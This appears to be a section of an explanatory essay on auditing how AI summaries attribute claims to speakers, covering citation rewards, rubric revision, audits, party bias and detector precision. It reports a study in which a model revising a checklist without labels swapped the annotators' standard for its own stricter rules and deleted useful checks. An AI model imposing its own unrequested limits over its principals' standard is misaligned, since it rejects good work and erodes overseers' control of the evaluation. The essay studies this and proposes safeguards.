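Another approach is to make the model cite the passage behind each claim. The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), a study of AI research assistants, works roughly like this:

1. Extract the claims from the answer, with any citations attached to them.
2. Ask a language model whether the cited text supports each claim fully (1 point), partially (0.5) or not at all (0).
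3. For a claim without a citation, ask whether it needed one.
4. Combine these scores with a measure of how precise the citations are, and with the share of citations that point to a real source.

A judge might decide that the councillor's remark partially supports sentence 4 and give the sentence half a point. That would lower the average of a good summary but raise the average of a poor one, so the reward wouldn't consistently discourage the attribution. To discourage it, a developer could give no points for partial support whenever the sentence says "she said" or "she thinks".

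Training of this kind can greatly improve citations. *sui-1* (2026) is a summarization model with 24 billion parameters, trained on synthetic examples with software-verified citations. It scored 84 per cent for accuracy, as judged by a language model, compared with 43 to 56 per cent for the models it was tested against. Better citations don't guarantee better answers, though. In the experiments with *C²-Cite* (2026), an earlier system called Front scored high on citations, but its answers were less correct than those of some other systems.

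A citation also can't show whether the councillor asserted something or only implied it, because the same remark is the correct citation for both sentence 1 and sentence 4. For each attribution, the model could instead record the speaker, her exact words and whether the claim is an assertion or an inference. Ordinary software can check whether those words appear in the transcript under that speaker's name, which would catch invented quotations and many mix-ups between speakers. Deciding whether she asserted the claim still takes judgement. As far as published work shows, this record is also only a proposal.

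### Whose standard a checklist contains

All these methods need a standard for good attribution. Developers often write it as a rubric, a checklist for a language model to apply. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model revises such a rubric.

In one experiment, the researchers used summaries of chats and meetings that human annotators had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten yes-or-no checks, and a summary passed only if every answer was yes. The researchers then showed the model 46 of the summaries, with the annotators' labels and the verdicts a judge had reached using the checks. They asked it to work out the annotators' standard and revise the checks to match.

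Opus made the checks on factual support and causes more lenient because the annotators had accepted plausible interpretations, such as a remark about what a set of ratings suggests. It added a check on whether paraphrases keep the meaning of key terms. It also extended an existing check on agreement, so that a summary fails if it presents one participant's judgement as a joint conclusion. For example, if only one councillor says that the roof should come first, "The councillors concluded that the roof should come first" would fail.

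The researchers tested the new checklist on 100 other summaries, 51 of them consistent. It passed 40 of the consistent summaries (78.4 per cent) and caught 81.6 per cent of the inconsistent ones. They then asked Opus to review the checklist for ambiguities and gaps, this time without labels. After one round of review, the checklist passed only 28 of the consistent summaries (54.9 per cent), and after a second it passed 30 (58.8 per cent). After both rounds, it rejected ten more consistent summaries than before and caught only two more inconsistent ones.

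Opus wrote in its notes that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit". It had replaced the annotators' "reasonable reading" with a requirement that the conversation clearly imply each claim. Some of its new checks seem sensible, such as those requiring a summary to report a speaker's final position and not to take sarcasm literally. But each extra check is another chance to reject a good summary. If ten checks each independently fail 5 per cent of good summaries, only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten.

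This experiment uses the annotators' labels to define a good summary, so the stricter checklist counts as worse, though someone who holds the strict view of attribution might prefer it. Neither version is neutral, since the first revision brought the checklist closer to the annotators' standard and the later ones replaced part of that standard with Opus's own. Nobody consulted the speakers in the conversations, who might have disagreed with both standards.

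A second experiment, on answers and news summaries, shows that a strict rule against inference can reject faithful responses. One check prohibited conclusions and inferences beyond what the source directly supports. It rejected 21 or 22 of the 40 question-answering responses that annotators considered faithful, depending on the run.

Changing the judge model made much less difference than changing the checklist. In a separate test on security reports, changing the content of the checks moved the share of correct reports that passed from 2 to 100 per cent, while changing the judge usually moved it by a few points. All the judges were Claude models, so judges from other companies might differ more. The samples were also fairly small.

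Asgari and colleagues recommend recording where each check came from and not letting a model rewrite checks that are based on human labels. They also measure what each check contributes. When three checks reject the same summary, each gets a third of the credit if the summary was bad, or a third of the blame if it was good. A check should stay if it is the only one that catches some bad summary. In the security test, models that reviewed checklists without seeing any labels deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had been the only check to catch some flaw, and just two had wrongly failed a correct report.

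Together, these two safeguards recovered about half of the lost passes on the conversation summaries. Without them, a developer who uses a model-revised checklist as a reward may train the summarizer to match the reviewing model's preferences instead of the annotators' judgement.

### An audit, step by step

A model can do well on its training reward and still misreport people, so developers also need to examine finished summaries. An audit of attributions could have six steps:

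1. Take a random sample of summaries from each setting, such as debates, documents and user messages.
2. List every attribution in each summary, including implicit ones such as "for the councillor, the pool was a mistake".
3. Classify each attribution by the seven types, from assertion to imputed motive. Record its wording and any label, and mark separately any claim that belongs to another speaker or has no basis in the source.
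4. Have two annotators independently find the source passage and judge whether it supports the attribution as worded, without knowing which system wrote the summary.
5. Ask the speakers whether they accept the attributions.
6. Compare errors and omissions across political sides.

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tried parts of this in *Evaluation-as-Search*, an audit of AI meeting assistants. They generated questions that a participant might ask and had a language model grade the answers. Their system used earlier failures to choose which kinds of question to try next. On five transcripts, 7.1 per cent of its questions exposed a failure, compared with 2.9 per cent when it chose the kinds of question at random. A targeted search is therefore a good way to collect examples of errors, but it would overstate how often users encounter them. To estimate that rate, an auditor needs the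 random sample in the first step.

The results also show why the settings should be reported separately. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0 per cent of questions about product-design meetings and 3.4 per cent of those about parliamentary sessions. But 41 per cent of the parliamentary failures were severe, compared with 22 per cent of the product-design failures.

Khairy and colleagues had a language model sort the failures of three assistants into eight categories. Overconfident paraphrase made up 27.3 per cent of the failures and speaker misattribution 16.0 per cent. Ramnath and colleagues' categories include words a speaker never said and assumptions about a speaker's gender or race. None of these categories separates an implicature from an unexpressed premise or an imputed motive, so sorting by the seven types is still a proposal.

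Using two annotators is common practice. They should record their verdicts before discussing them, because a disagreement over sentence 4 may mean that the remark is ambiguous and that "she thinks" was too strong.

Auditing AI summaries of meetings by asking the speakers seems to be untried. An auditor could ask the councillor three separate questions about sentence 4: whether she said it, whether she meant it, and whether a summary may put it in her name. She might answer no, yes and no. The auditor could also include a good argument that she never made. If she claims it as hers, her approval of the other flattering attributions is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

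### Comparing political sides

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tried the sixth step in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. They had five language models summarize European Parliament debates, then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the speeches. This comparison catches errors that ordinary similarity scores can miss, such as a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support.

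The summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they left out less of what those speakers said. Misrepresentation played a smaller part. An audit that counted only false attributions would therefore have missed most of the difference. The models also tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate and represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't help. Summarizing each speech separately before combining them reduced the bias against the middle of the debate, but the differences between parties and languages remained.

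An assistant may make more errors about one party for reasons other than political bias. That party's members may speak later, use more irony or make longer arguments. To check for bias, an auditor could swap the party labels in a transcript, leave the speeches unchanged and have the assistant summarize it again. If the errors move with the labels, the assistant is responding to the party. This test is also a proposal, and it works only if the speeches don't reveal the party.

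The comparison also needs a lot of data. Suppose 6 per cent of attributions to one side are bad and 12 per cent of those to the other. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs about

10.5 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.06² ≈ 470

attributions from each side. (The 10.5 comes from the two chosen error rates.) The real number is higher, because several errors may come from one badly misread speech.

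### How often a flag is right

Checking about a thousand attributions by hand is expensive, so auditors will want software to flag the suspicious ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that 9 per cent of attributions are bad, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 attributions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
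| Bad | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Good | 91 | 819 | 910 |
| Total | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |

Only 72 of the 163 flags are correct, or about 44 per cent. There are ten times as many good attributions as bad ones, so even a decent detector with a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 30 per cent of attributions were bad, 77 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The share of an evaluator's flags that are right depends on how common failures are. Khairy and colleagues report that 85 per cent of their evaluator's flags were right and that it caught 81 per cent of failures. Their test set mixed good answers with weak and deliberately damaged ones, and they treated other language models' ratings as correct. If half the answers in that set were failures, the evaluator wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the good ones. With the same error rates, only about 36 per cent of its flags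 would be right where 9 per cent of answers are failures.

A detector that flags almost everything can also score well when most of the test set is bad. One of Asgari and colleagues' checklists rejected nearly every security report, including 94 per cent of the correct ones. If 90 per cent of the reports had been flawed, it would still have been 89 per cent accurate. A developer should therefore report separately how many bad attributions a detector catches and how many good ones it flags.

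The share of flagged attributions is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Here it is 16.3 per cent, nearly twice the true 9 per cent. An auditor who knows how the detector performs can correct for this:

(0.163 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.09.

The correction has to use the detector's error rates for each party. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 15 per cent of good attributions to one party, because its members are often ironic, and 10 per cent of those to the other. If 9 per cent of attributions to each party are bad and the detector catches 80 per cent of them, it will flag about 21 per cent of all attributions to the first party and 16 per cent of those to the second. The assistant would then appear to misreport the first party more often, although it misreports both at the same rate.

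People therefore need to review the flagged attributions before anyone publishes an error rate or uses the flags in training. They should also check a random sample of each party's unflagged attributions, since 18 of the 90 bad attributions in the illustration were not flagged.
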